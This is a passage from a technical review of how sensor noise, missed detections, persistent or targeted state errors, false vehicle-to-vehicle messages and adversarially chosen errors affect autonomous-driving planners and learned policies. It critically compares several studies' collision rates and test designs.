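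More recent tests have found much more fragile learned policies. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, studied policies whose main input is 120 lidar-like distances instead of a table of vehicles. The software rescales each distance, which can reach 50 metres, to between 0 and 1. The researchers added Gaussian noise and ran 500 scenarios based on Waymo recordings at each noise level.

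One of the policies was trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a reinforcement-learning method designed to keep the expected cost of safety violations below a limit. Each step in which the car hits something or is off the road adds 2 to the cost. Without noise, the CPO policy's average cost was about 2, equivalent to one such step per scenario. It rose to more than 10 even at relatively low noise levels.

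Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested a remedy called SRPL, which trains a second network to predict how many steps remain before the next violation and passes the prediction to the driving policy along with the observation. With SRPL, CPO's cost stayed below 3 at every noise level. The predictor receives the same noisy distances as the policy, so it has no additional information about the true state. SRPL seems to help by making the policy's actions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared the actions for 100 observations with and without noise, and found that SRPL made the actions considerably less variable at a noise level of 0.1, or five metres, but only slightly less variable at half a metre.

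The improvement for CPO came with a lower success rate without noise, where the version with SRPL reached its destination in 82% of scenarios, compared with 88% for the original. Keswani and Bhattacharyya state that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic sensor faults remain to be tested. A persistent error might well give a different result, since a policy that responds less to small changes in its input can still respond wrongly to an input that is consistently inaccurate.

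The most recent of these tests is in *REINS* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planner that uses a language model to write driving rules, such as slowing down when the gap is too short. The planner stores the rules that pass a check and retrieves the relevant ones at each step. Before acting, it uses a learned model of the traffic to predict the results of the best candidate actions over the next five steps, or one second. *REINS* compares this planner with Plan-R1, a policy trained by reinforcement learning with rewards shaped by a language model.

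Both planners drove in highway-env for 100 steps at five steps a second, among up to 15 observable vehicles that reacted to them. Cui and colleagues added Gaussian noise to each observed variable, in proportion to how much it normally varies. In a separate condition, they dropped 5% of the frames.

| Condition | Episodes with a collision, REINS (%) | Episodes with a collision, Plan-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
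| No noise | 5.67 | 12.83 |
| 2.5% noise | 5.92 | 13.71 |
| 5% noise | 6.51 | 15.42 |
| 10% noise | 8.14 | 19.87 |
| 5% of frames dropped | 6.88 | 16.50 |

At 10% noise, the collision rate rose by 7.0 percentage points for Plan-R1 and by 2.5 for REINS. But Plan-R1 started from a much higher rate, and the relative increases were 55% and 44%. REINS is therefore somewhat more robust to noise, but most of the difference in their collision rates at 10% noise was already present without noise. Cui and colleagues attribute the robustness of REINS to safety margins in the rules and to the one-second prediction.

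The percentages are hard to translate into metres. If the gap to the car ahead typically varies by 20 metres, 10% noise is an error of two metres. The variables also overlap, since they include the distance to the car ahead, its speed and the time to collision. If each gets its own random error, the planner still has one accurate value when another is wrong. A real position error would usually make both the distance and the time to collision wrong.

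The dropped frames were probably a mild error as well. If the simulator drops each frame independently, an episode would be missing about five frames, nearly all of them isolated. Only about 1% of episodes would have three or more frames missing in a row, a gap of at least 0.6 seconds. Even so, the collision rate rose by 29% for Plan-R1 and by 21% for REINS.

### Short and long absences

Six years earlier, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) had varied the length of absences as well as their frequency in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system whose planner was not a learned policy like those discussed so far. They bypassed its perception software and supplied the list of objects directly from a simulator.

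In the main scenario, the ego vehicle came up behind a car averaging 7, 10 or 15 m/s and followed it to a red light. A two-state Markov chain determined when the car was missing from the list. The researchers varied the share of time the car was detected from 0 to 100%, and the average time between changes up to ten seconds. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

The share of runs without a collision rose with the car's detection rate up to about 75%, above which more frequent detection made no clear difference. The length of the longest period in which the car went undetected had a much stronger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when the car was undetected for much of the time, as long as each gap was short. The two measures are related, since a car that is often undetected will also tend to have longer gaps. Still, the detection rate alone would have been a poor guide to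 safety in this scenario.

The same study contains a counterexample. A pedestrian crossed the road in front of the ego vehicle, and Apollo detected the pedestrian in every frame. But in each frame, the tracker had some chance of losing the link to earlier frames and treating the pedestrian as a new object. As this chance approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that the pedestrian would cross the vehicle's path, and failed to brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this to a March 2018 accident in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian.

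In this case, frequent brief errors caused the problem. Apollo needed the position of the car ahead only occasionally because that car was already in the ego vehicle's path. The pedestrian was not yet in the path, so Apollo had to track the pedestrian across several frames to predict where they were going. Even a brief tracking loss restarts that process, and frequent enough losses can prevent it from finishing.

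They also added independent Gaussian errors to pedestrians' positions, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees in direction. These errors had little effect on safety. Apollo failed in one of the two scenarios even with exact positions, so that scenario was uninformative. In the other, larger errors made its behaviour less consistent but not clearly less safe.

Ganiuly and colleagues found that long absences had a similar effect in their simulated highway tests. When the car ahead disappeared from the detector's output for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with none when detection was normal. The crashes happened after the car had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and braked an average of 0.6 seconds late. A constant error had a weaker effect. When the observed distance was always 20% too large, the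 controller braked half a second late, and the time to collision fell below one second in 18.7% of runs.

Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The emergency brake was supposed to act when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and it acted in 6.1% of the normal runs, yet the lowest time to collision in any of those runs was 1.6 seconds. The direction of the results is probably more reliable than the exact numbers. Both controllers also followed simple rules, and a learned policy might handle a reappearing car better or worse.

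Whether missing a vehicle matters also depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) gives the example of a car ahead that is faster than the ego vehicle. Missing it may have no consequences, because the gap is growing.

A mathematical analysis gives one reason to treat missed detections differently from noise. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a linear controller of the kind that keeps a car a set distance behind another. In their model, a Markov chain determines when detections are missed, and each measurement also contains independent Gaussian noise. They derived a condition under which the average squared deviation from the target stays bounded.

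That condition depends on the controller and on how quickly detections switch on and off, but not on the size of the noise, which only affects how large the deviation can get. For a given controller, doubling the noise quadruples Yan and colleagues' upper bound on the squared deviation, so the bound on the deviation itself doubles. If detections are absent for too long, there may be no bound, because the vehicle spends too much time without feedback. Yan and colleagues proved that their condition is sufficient, not that it is necessary, so a system that fails it could still be stable. Their proof is also for linear controllers, and a neural network can respond to noise in ways that a linear controller cannot, as CPO's fivefold increase in cost illustrates.

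### Correlated noise in a planner's commands

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of independent and persistent noise for learned planners. It adds noise to the planner's commands for acceleration and steering rate, not to its observations. This noise corresponds to crosswinds or badly aligned wheels, so the results apply only indirectly to state errors.

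The comparison covers five planners. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, PLUTO combines imitation with a layer of rules, CaRL learned by reinforcement, and PDM-Closed uses only rules. All five drove in nuPlan, which scores each scenario from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. A serious safety violation reduces the scenario's score to zero.

Canevaro and colleagues tested independent noise at three strengths, with standard deviations in acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². Their correlated noise was an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with a correlation time of half a second. At the highest strength, PlanTF's score fell from 84.27 to 51.97 with independent noise and to 42.69 with correlated noise. CaRL's score stayed above 85 in both cases. The researchers conclude that imitation planners can partly correct independent errors at the next step,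 but cannot recover when errors accumulate over many steps.

The correlated noise was weaker than the independent noise at any given moment, which matters when judging that explanation. Canevaro and colleagues used the same three numbers for both kinds of noise, but the numbers mean different things. For independent noise, 1.5 is the typical error in acceleration at each step. For the correlated noise, which comes from an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, 1.5 is the strength of the random pushes, and the typical error that results is only about half as large, roughly 0.8 m/s².

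Over time the order reverses. If each simulation step lasts 0.1 seconds and nothing corrects the errors, independent noise at the highest strength will have changed the vehicle's speed by about 1.8 m/s after 15 seconds. Correlated noise at the highest strength will have changed it by about 2.8 m/s, and at the middle strength by about 1.9 m/s. The fairest comparison by accumulated size is therefore between independent noise at the highest strength and correlated noise at the middle strength. These are the scores with replayed traffic:

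| Planner | No noise | Independent, highest | Correlated, middle | Correlated, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 92.39 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 80.05 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 72.08 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 68.03 | 52.90 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 54.46 | 42.69 |
| *Uncorrected change in speed after 15 s* | *0* | *1.8 m/s* | *1.9 m/s* | *2.8 m/s* |

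Correlated noise does no more harm than independent noise when the two accumulate to about the same size. All five planners scored slightly higher with correlated noise, though several of the differences are within the variation between the three random seeds. The conclusion also holds if a step lasts 0.05 seconds, the interval between frames in the recordings. Independent noise then accumulates more slowly, and its middle strength roughly matches the lowest strength of correlated noise. At these strengths, PlanTF scored 68.83 with independent noise and 79.29 with correlated noise.

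The results support the view that persistence is harmful. An error that keeps its sign for half a second pushes the vehicle further than a series of errors that partly cancel, even if each of those is twice as large. The scores don't show that imitation planners have any difficulty with correlated noise beyond this effect. However, the score also includes comfort, which independent noise may reduce more than correlated noise does because it makes the acceleration jump at every step.

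CaRL's advantage is large in every condition. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that this is because a policy that explores at random during training often has to recover from its own mistakes. That is plausible, but CaRL was the only reinforcement-learning planner in the comparison, and its training reward closely resembled the nuPlan score. They acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations. Reinforcement learning does not make a policy robust to every kind of error, since CPO was also trained this way and performed badly when its observations were noisy.

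They also repeated the test on recordings from four German cities and San Francisco, where all the planners did worse even without noise. They report that noise made driving in an unfamiliar city even harder. Scores fell further with noise, but by less than in the familiar cities, because a planner that already fails most scenarios has fewer points to lose. With correlated noise at the highest strength, PlanTF lost 11 points in the new cities, from 34.00 to 23.07, compared with 42 points in the original ones.

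These results also may not apply directly to state errors because a planner may be unable to detect such errors. When a crosswind pushes the vehicle sideways, the planner's next observation shows how far it has moved, and the planner can steer back. But if the list of vehicles places a car 4.5 metres too far ahead, every later observation contains the same error. A controller with memory could learn to compensate for a steady crosswind, but it could not detect a constant position error from that list alone. Persistence may therefore matter more for observations than *Shift & Drift* suggests for commands. Researchers could test this directly by adding slow drift to the observed positions and varying only φ while keeping σ fixed.

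## Errors about particular vehicles

How long an error lasts matters only if it affects a vehicle that the ego vehicle has to respond to. A controller may observe a dozen cars, and at any moment the observed positions of most of them could be wrong by several metres without changing what the ego vehicle should do. Targeted errors affect only chosen vehicles, but "targeted" can describe several different tests, which can give opposite results.

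### The same error on different cars

Suppose the car ahead is 10 metres away and the ego vehicle is closing the gap at 5 m/s. If both keep their speeds, they will collide in two seconds. The table shows how this situation looks with an error of the size used in the Safe-RMM tests, and with only the position or only the speed wrong. The last column gives the steady braking needed to just avoid a collision, which is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap.

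| Error in the other car's state | Observed gap (m) | Observed closing speed (m/s) | Time to contact (s) | Braking that seems necessary (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| +4.5 m and +4.5 m/s | 14.5 | 0.5 | 29 | 0.01 |
| −4.5 m and −4.5 m/s | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| +4.5 m only | 14.5 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.86 |
| +4.5 m/s only | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.01 |

The ego vehicle seems to have half a minute with the positive error, but with the negative one it seems to need to brake almost as hard as a car can on a dry road. If it brakes that hard, a car close behind might run into it.

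Most of the false reassurance comes from the error in speed. For example, a rule might brake when contact is less than two seconds away. If only the position is wrong, the rule brakes at a true gap of 5.5 metres, which leaves enough room. If the speed is also wrong and the error persists, the ego vehicle observes a gap of 4.5 metres and a closing speed of 0.5 m/s at the moment of impact. Contact still seems nine seconds away, so the rule never brakes.

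The same error could instead affect a car whose lane never meets the ego vehicle's path, such as one on the far side of a divided road. The right action would then stay the same however large the error is. A learned policy might still react, because the network takes every row of the table as input and training does not guarantee that it ignores the irrelevant ones. Deleting one vehicle at a time from the table would show which rows a given policy responds to.

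Averages over randomly chosen vehicles are hard to interpret when only some of the vehicles matter. If the ego vehicle observes ten cars, only one of them matters, and an error on that one causes a crash half the time, then a test that adds the error to one randomly chosen car will record crashes in 5% of episodes. The Safe-RMM tests, which misplaced a random subset of the cars, have this problem too.

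### Four choices in a targeted test

The tester has to choose the vehicle whose observed state will be wrong, which Shi and colleagues call the fault target. If several vehicles have controllers under test, the tester also has to choose the recipient, the vehicle that receives the wrong state. Four vehicles form 12 pairs of recipient and target, and ten form 90. Many of these pairs are harmless. In *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno (2025) simulated platoons, lines of vehicles that use radio messages to follow each other closely. Each follower used only the messages from the vehicle directly in front of it, so false messages from the last vehicle would have affected no other vehicle. In the smaller platoons, the researchers never picked that vehicle as the faulty one.

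Another choice is whether all observers share the error. If noise affects the lidar points that a vehicle records from another car, only that vehicle misplaces the car. If a car broadcasts a wrong position, every vehicle that relies on the message misplaces the car in the same way. The shared error can still affect those vehicles differently. A car that reports itself 4.5 metres too far forward looks further away to the vehicle behind it and closer to the vehicle in front, which can make the driver behind careless and the driver in front cautious.

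Errors that observers do not share pose a different danger because the vehicles may disagree. Suppose two CAVs and a third car are approaching a junction. The CAVs can at least agree on which of them goes first if both have the same wrong position for the third car, but if only one has the wrong position, each may decide that it should go first.

Such disagreements can arise without a faulty sensor. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIGN-MAPPO*, studied a simulated junction without traffic lights, where messages could arrive late or not at all. Each CAV keeps the last valid record it received for every other vehicle. If one CAV has a current record of a car travelling at 10 m/s and another has a record that is a second old, the two recorded positions differ by 10 metres. In this design, a learned policy proposes whether each CAV should stop or go, the CAVs share these proposals, and each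 checks for conflicts before it moves. The collision rate in the main test was 0.10%, but this reflects the whole design, including predictions of what human drivers intend, so it does not measure the danger of the disagreements alone.

The last choice is whether the errors are random or meant to do harm. A tester can make this choice separately for the target, the recipient, the timing, and the sign and size of the error. Shi and colleagues picked the vehicles at random, but in some tests they trained an opponent to set the errors.

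### Four vehicles at a motorway merge

The simulation is a modified version of highway-env in which a one-lane ramp joins a one-lane main road. Four CAVs must pass the merging point without colliding, and all four use the same learned policy to set their acceleration. Each vehicle observes its own state exactly. It also observes up to four neighbours, the nearest vehicle ahead and the nearest behind in each of the two lanes.

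For each neighbour, the observation contains its presence, lane, relative position and relative speed. Only the position and speed can be wrong, each within a fixed limit. Shi and colleagues consider presence and lane difficult to disturb, so the study contains no missed detections. When a fault occurs, one randomly chosen vehicle observes one randomly chosen neighbour incorrectly.

The errors are either random or learned. Random errors are drawn uniformly between the negative and positive limits. Learned errors come from a fault-injection agent, a second neural network that receives the true observations of all four vehicles and learns to lower the sum of their rewards. Those rewards fall with every step and every collision, and rise when the vehicles keep a suitable speed and finish early.

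The study compares three policies. The basic one uses MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together. The full method, OFT-MARL, adds a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier observations. This network estimates each neighbour's true state and the probability that the observed state is faulty, and the policy receives these estimates along with the raw observation. The third policy is OFT-MARL without the recurrent network. It keeps OFT-MARL's change to the training, which gives the true states to the networks that evaluate the vehicles' actions.

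Shi and colleagues first trained the basic policy without faults and then introduced random ones. In one episode, vehicle 1 misplaced vehicle 4 at step 9, did not slow down, and a collision followed at step 11. They then trained all three policies with random faults, froze them, and trained a new fault-injection agent against each. The results are averages in which "steps" is the time taken:

| Policy trained with random faults | Faults in the test | Collision rate (%) | Reward | Steps |
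|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Random | 21.2 | −1.26 | 17.39 |
| Basic | Learned | 18.4 | −4.91 | 18.45 |
| OFT-MARL without memory | Random | 14.4 | −0.49 | 17.55 |
| OFT-MARL without memory | Learned | 10.6 | −5.56 | 18.90 |
| OFT-MARL | Random | 12.9 | −0.14 | 17.54 |
| OFT-MARL | Learned | 13.3 | −5.72 | 18.86 |

The learned faults cut the reward sharply for all three policies, but two of the three crashed less often than with random faults. The agent was trained to lower the policies' reward and learned to do so by delaying the vehicles, and vehicles that brake too much tend to crash less. A tester looking for crashes would have to reward the agent for causing them. A tester could also misjudge the learned faults by looking only at the collision rates, which make them seem milder than random faults, or only at the rewards, which might suggest that they caused more crashes.

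Two traced episodes show both effects. In each, vehicle 4 misobserves vehicle 2 at step 9. In the first episode, the agent makes vehicle 2 appear farther forward and faster than it is. Vehicle 4 therefore overestimates the time between them, and the two collide at step 11. In the second, the agent makes vehicle 2 appear farther back and slower than it is. Vehicle 4 brakes to avoid a collision that was not about to happen, and vehicles 1 and 3 then brake in turn. Vehicle 3 does not pass the merging point until step 15, far behind vehicle 2. As in the two-second example, the direction of the error determines whether it causes a crash or a delay.

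The random and learned faults probably differ in the size of their errors, which weakens the comparison between them. The Safe-RMM tests had the same weakness. In a later test in the same study, the agent's position errors averaged 9.10 metres and their squares averaged 86.68, so most of the errors were within about two metres of the average size. The agent was therefore probably pushing them close to the limit most of the time. Uniform random errors average only half the limit in size, and they may partly cancel from step to step, whereas the agent can keep pushing in one direction. A fairer baseline would have been an error at the limit with a random sign, held for as long as the fault lasts.

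### Training against the learned faults

In the next experiment, the policies and the fault-injection agent trained together. Averaged over repeated training runs, the collision rate was 22.9% for the basic policy, 15.1% for OFT-MARL without memory and 12.5% for the full method. A basic policy trained and tested without any faults crashed in 11.3% of episodes. That rate is high partly because the researchers deliberately made the task hard by varying the starting speeds, setting strict gaps and giving the vehicles different acceleration.

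Shi and colleagues conclude that OFT-MARL performs almost as well with faults as without them. But 11.3% is the rate of the basic method, and OFT-MARL itself does much better when nothing is wrong. This is clear from their final comparison, for which they selected the best of six trained policies for each method. It includes agents trained against each of the three methods, and an agent trained afresh against the finished policy. The collision rates, in percent, were:

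| Faults in the test | OFT-MARL | OFT-MARL without memory | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| Random | 10.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Learned against OFT-MARL | 6.8 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| Learned against OFT-MARL without memory | 8.7 | 13.2 | 15.9 |
| Learned against the basic policy | 8.2 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| Learned afresh against the policy in the test | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.6 |

OFT-MARL has the lowest collision rate in every row, which is good evidence that it helps, but its rate is still roughly three to four times as high with faults as without them. For both versions of OFT-MARL, random faults caused more collisions than any learned faults, including those from an agent trained specifically against the policy. Only the basic policy crashed most often when the faults came from an agent newly trained against it.

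Choosing the best of six policies also makes the results look better than those of a typical training run. The gap between 2.4% for the best OFT-MARL policy and the averages above suggests that training runs vary a lot, so some of the differences between methods could be due to chance.

Training with learned faults seems to have helped more with delays than with collisions. A newly trained agent lowered the reward of the best OFT-MARL policy only to −1.63, and the average time was 17.97 steps. The reward of the policies trained on random faults had fallen to −5.72, and they needed 18.86 steps, although those figures are averages over all runs.

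### Detecting the false observation

The recurrent network can detect a fault because vehicles move smoothly, so if a car appears to jump six metres between two steps, the observation is wrong. Shi and colleagues checked the 69,456 judgements the network made over 1,000 episodes. It detected 9,296 of the 9,708 faulty cases, a recall of 95.8%. It raised 37 false alarms, so 99.6% of its alarms were correct.

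The corrections were less exact. The network's estimates reduced the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres and the average speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 m/s. If both errors were positive, the car that is two seconds from contact would look 12.4 seconds away with the average uncorrected errors and 3.8 seconds away with the remaining errors, which is still almost twice the true time.

Sudden errors are easier to detect than gradual ones. In one example, vehicle 3 suddenly appeared to vehicle 2 to be 6 metres too far forward. The network flagged the fault at once and estimated vehicle 3's position to within 0.8 metres. In another, the position error grew by 1 metre per step and the speed error by 0.4 m/s. The network recognised the fault only three steps later, when vehicle 3 appeared 4 metres too far forward and 1.6 m/s too fast. By then, a vehicle in a tight merge might already have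 acted. The network's estimate then reduced the position error to 1.4 metres.

Training the network requires the true states, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road. The faults in this check also came from the same kind of agent that the network had trained with. The network might well miss an error that is constant from the start. The errors in the Safe-RMM tests would be easier to notice, because they made a car's listed speed inconsistent with how fast its listed position changed.

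### Errors that arrive by radio

When a CAV broadcasts its own state, every vehicle in range receives the same numbers. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but *VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) points out that an authentic message can still be incorrect. For example, a car with a faulty satellite receiver signs and sends the wrong position. *Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2025) counts both faults, such as satellite positioning drift, and deliberate lies as "misbehaviour", because both pose the same danger to the receiving vehicle.

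Researchers often take their categories of false message from a dataset that van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, built from simulated traffic in Luxembourg. The original version has five:

| Category | Position the car broadcasts | Resulting position error |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | One fixed point on the map | Changes as the car moves |
| Constant offset | True position plus 250 m along one map axis and −150 m along the other | The same in every message, about 290 m |
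| Random | A new random point in the simulated area for every message | New each time, not centred on zero |
| Random offset | True position plus a new random shift of up to 300 m along each axis | New each time, centred on zero |
| Eventual stop | True position at first, then the same point repeatedly | Grows as the car drives on |

These errors are far larger than those in most tests of learned controllers. If a car 30 metres ahead reports that it is 290 metres away, it is in effect missing from its real position, so for the vehicle behind it the error is more like a missed detection than a small position error.

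VeReMi is a set of logs of the messages each vehicle received, made for testing software that detects false messages. No vehicle in it brakes or swerves because of a false message. The current version, *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026), has 15 kinds of attack, including constant and random offsets in both position and speed. One-fifth of the vehicles send false data. The researchers alter the messages after the simulation has finished, keeping each false message consistent across all its receivers. According to VeReMi's *Datasets*, these attacks are harder to detect than those in the 2020 version. Researchers also still use the older data to study detection. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) uses constant positions, constant offsets and random positions from VeReMi to test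 a detector on messages with missing values.

Ghiro and colleagues tested several of the VeReMi categories in closed loop. Four vehicles drove in a platoon at about 100 km/h, about 15 metres apart, under a conventional controller, not a learned one. Without any defence, every run ended in a collision when a vehicle broadcast a constant position, a random position or an eventual stop. Random offsets to the true position caused no collisions, and neither did two kinds of random speed error.

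Ghiro and colleagues attribute the crashes to how heavily the controller relies on the distance to the vehicle in front. This explains why speed errors had little effect, but not why random offsets in position were harmless. The offsets were probably harmless because they are centred on the true position and change ten times a second, so they average out. Random points on a map also change each time, but their average is somewhere in the middle of the map, so the errors do not cancel.

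Their defence combines a neural network with physical checks, such as whether a car could have reached its new position from the last one. When it detects a false message, the platoon widens its gaps to about 35 metres and the vehicles switch to their own sensors. This prevented all collisions in the three categories that caused a collision in every run without the defence. The earlier study by Franceschini and colleagues used a simpler detector and also tested longer platoons. Its overall collision rate fell from 58% to 2%, and the detector typically reacted in about a quarter of a second.

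Neither study included a constant offset, which could be a serious gap. The neural network receives the differences between successive messages, in which a constant offset cancels out. The physical checks on successive positions have the same limitation. A further check rejects a car that claims to be beyond radio range, about 200 metres away, but that would not reveal an error of a few metres. The defence could notice such an offset when it begins, but probably not afterwards. The vehicle's own radar could reveal it by measuring the distance directly. Comparing data with other vehicles would help only if they had also measured the car's position with their own sensors, because every vehicle that receives a false message gets the same wrong value.

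*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent closed-loop test of false messages. It simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 sent false messages and 150 others adjusted their speed in response to what they received. The simulation included 76 kinds of attack in nine groups. In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46.19 m/s (166 km/h). The vehicle behind it, which was barely moving, set its target speed to 18 m/s and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.57 m/s.

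False speeds and related motion data led to the largest increase in collisions, from 66 in the run without attacks to 105. The other eight groups led to between 60 and 76 collisions, but each was run only once, so those differences could easily be chance. Speed errors were harmless in the platoon but the most harmful kind here, so the danger depends on how the receiving vehicle uses the speed. These vehicles followed hand-written rules. The simulator's normal check for a safe following speed was off while they acted on a message, so they had no other way to detect the stationary car. A vehicle with working radar would probably have stopped.

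In one case from the same simulation, the harm spread beyond the vehicle that received the false message. A stationary car reported that it was accelerating, and vehicle A, which received the message, began to move. A then truthfully broadcast its own speed, and another vehicle, B, accelerated from rest in response. If B had checked A's message against its own radar, it would have found nothing wrong.

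## Searching for the errors that cause a crash

Testing with random errors can miss a weakness if only a few sequences of errors cause a crash. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the car ahead only if that car appears at least two metres too far away for ten steps in a row. If each error is drawn independently and uniformly between −3 and 3 metres, the chance of this in any given ten steps is one in 6¹⁰, or about one in 60 million. A tester who chooses the errors can set all ten to +3 metres and produce the crash at the first attempt.

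An adversarial error is a state error, within a stated limit, that a search or learning algorithm chooses to make the controller fail. Sadeghi and colleagues tuned two driving planners until neither crashed in 100 random samples of realistic perception errors per scenario. Their search for adversarial errors then found crashes in all five scenarios.

### An opponent that chooses the errors

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalized the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning, the policy π takes an action *a* in state *s*, the next state *s′* follows with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the policy earns a reward *R*. Zhang and colleagues add an opponent that replaces the true state *s* with an observed state *ŝ* from a permitted set *B*(*s*). The policy acts on *ŝ*, but what happens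 next still depends on *s*.

The simplest choice for *B*(*s*) is every observation within an error bound ε of the truth. With ε at three metres, the opponent can make a car 38 metres ahead appear anywhere from 35 to 41 metres away. At 20 m/s, the two-second rule from the earlier example brakes when the observed gap is below 40 metres, so the opponent can make the ego vehicle accelerate by choosing an observed gap of 41 metres. Once the true gap is under 37 metres at that speed, no permitted error can prevent the rule from braking.

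For a fixed policy, the value *V* of a state under the worst permitted errors satisfies this equation:

*V*(*s*) = min over *ŝ* in *B*(*s*) of Σₐ π(*a* | *ŝ*) Σₛ′ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ*V*(*s′*)]

*V* is the policy's expected total discounted reward from then on, and γ is the discount factor. The opponent minimises the immediate reward and the value of the next state together. It may therefore choose an error that does no immediate harm but makes a crash more likely later, such as one that makes the ego vehicle speed up well before a junction.

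Zhang and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the exact worst-case value. Driving has too many states for that calculation, but a tester can train a second neural network as the opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this approach for training, alternating between improving the policy and improving the opponent.

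Finding the best policy against such an opponent is harder. In an example with three states, the opponent makes each state look like another, so the policy that would be best without errors earns no reward. A policy that acts at random earns some, because it ignores the observation. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sometimes no policy is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

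They did find that the loss in value is at most a constant times the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted error can cause. This result motivates training policies to act similarly on true and altered observations, but it is a weak guarantee. With γ at 0.99, the constant is about 19,800 times the largest one-step reward, while two values cannot differ by more than 200 times that reward. The limit is therefore informative only if no permitted error changes the action probabilities by more than about one percentage point.

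### Errors that change only a little between steps

Nothing in this definition stops the opponent from placing a car three metres too far forward at one step and three metres too far back at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, call such jumps unrealistic and compare them to a wind that reverses direction from one moment to the next. A policy that prepares for them may be needlessly cautious. Their temporally coupled errors have to satisfy two limits:

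|*e*ₜ| ≤ ε and |*e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ| ≤ ε̄

The second limit, ε̄, is the most the error can change in one step. Liang and colleagues usually set it to a fifth of ε. If ε is three metres, the error can change by up to 0.6 metres per step and needs ten steps to go from −3 to +3. An ε̄ of 2ε or more has no effect. A constant bias satisfies any step limit because it doesn't change.

Liang and colleagues tested their training method, GRAD, on five simulated walking and running robots, not cars. GRAD builds a collection of policies and opponents, training each new policy against a mixture of the opponents and each new opponent against a mixture of the policies. Under temporally coupled errors in the observations, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest earlier method's.

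In a side experiment, Liang and colleagues trained opponents with different step limits against an earlier robust policy, WocaR-PPO. The opponent with a tight limit of 0.02 did the most damage, and looser limits led to less damage. But any sequence of errors that satisfies a tight limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot make the worst possible attack less damaging. The opponents with looser limits must have missed more damaging attacks, probably because they had more possibilities to search. A policy that withstands a learned opponent may therefore still fail against errors that the opponent did not find.

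In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) let the step limit grow by adding a fraction α of the previous error's size to it at each step. In the three-metre example with α at 0.1, the limit would pass six metres after about 20 steps, and from then on the error could jump anywhere within its bound. The growing limit therefore describes a fault that starts slowly better than one that stays gradual. They report that their training method cut safety costs under such errors by a factor of up to 190 across four tasks. A factor that large usually means one of the two costs was close to zero, so it is a poor guide to how many violations the method prevents.

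### Deleting a vehicle, then restoring it

The 2023 search by Sadeghi and colleagues runs the planner repeatedly with different errors and checks for collisions, so the tester doesn't need access to the planner's internal workings. The search also needs no neural network. One of their two planners computes a path by optimisation, and the other follows a given path with a standard car-following formula. Neither is a learned policy, but the same search would work on any learned policy that takes a list of vehicles as input.

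The aim is to find a crash for which the perception output looks as good as possible. Sadeghi and colleagues measured this with the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how accurate their boxes are. A perfect output scores 1. A second version, NDS-t, gives half the weight to a penalty for the longest unbroken absence of a vehicle, since a tracker can bridge short ones. The search has five steps:

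1. Run the scenario without errors and record how the other cars move.
2. Delete one car from the observed list for the whole run, and repeat this for each car in turn. Keep the cars whose absence causes a collision.
3. Shorten the absence of each of these cars by bisection. First find the latest start that still causes a collision, halving the range of possible times with each run, and then find the earliest end.
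4. Restore the car's detections in a random part of the remaining gap, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep the change if the score rises and the collision still happens.
5. Repeat step 4 until the allotted number of attempts runs out.

In a run of 200 frames, bisection takes about eight simulations to find the start of the gap and eight more to find the end. It assumes that a longer absence is at least as dangerous as a shorter one. This can be false, for example if a longer absence leads the ego vehicle to cross a junction before the other car arrives, so the search may miss the shortest dangerous gap.

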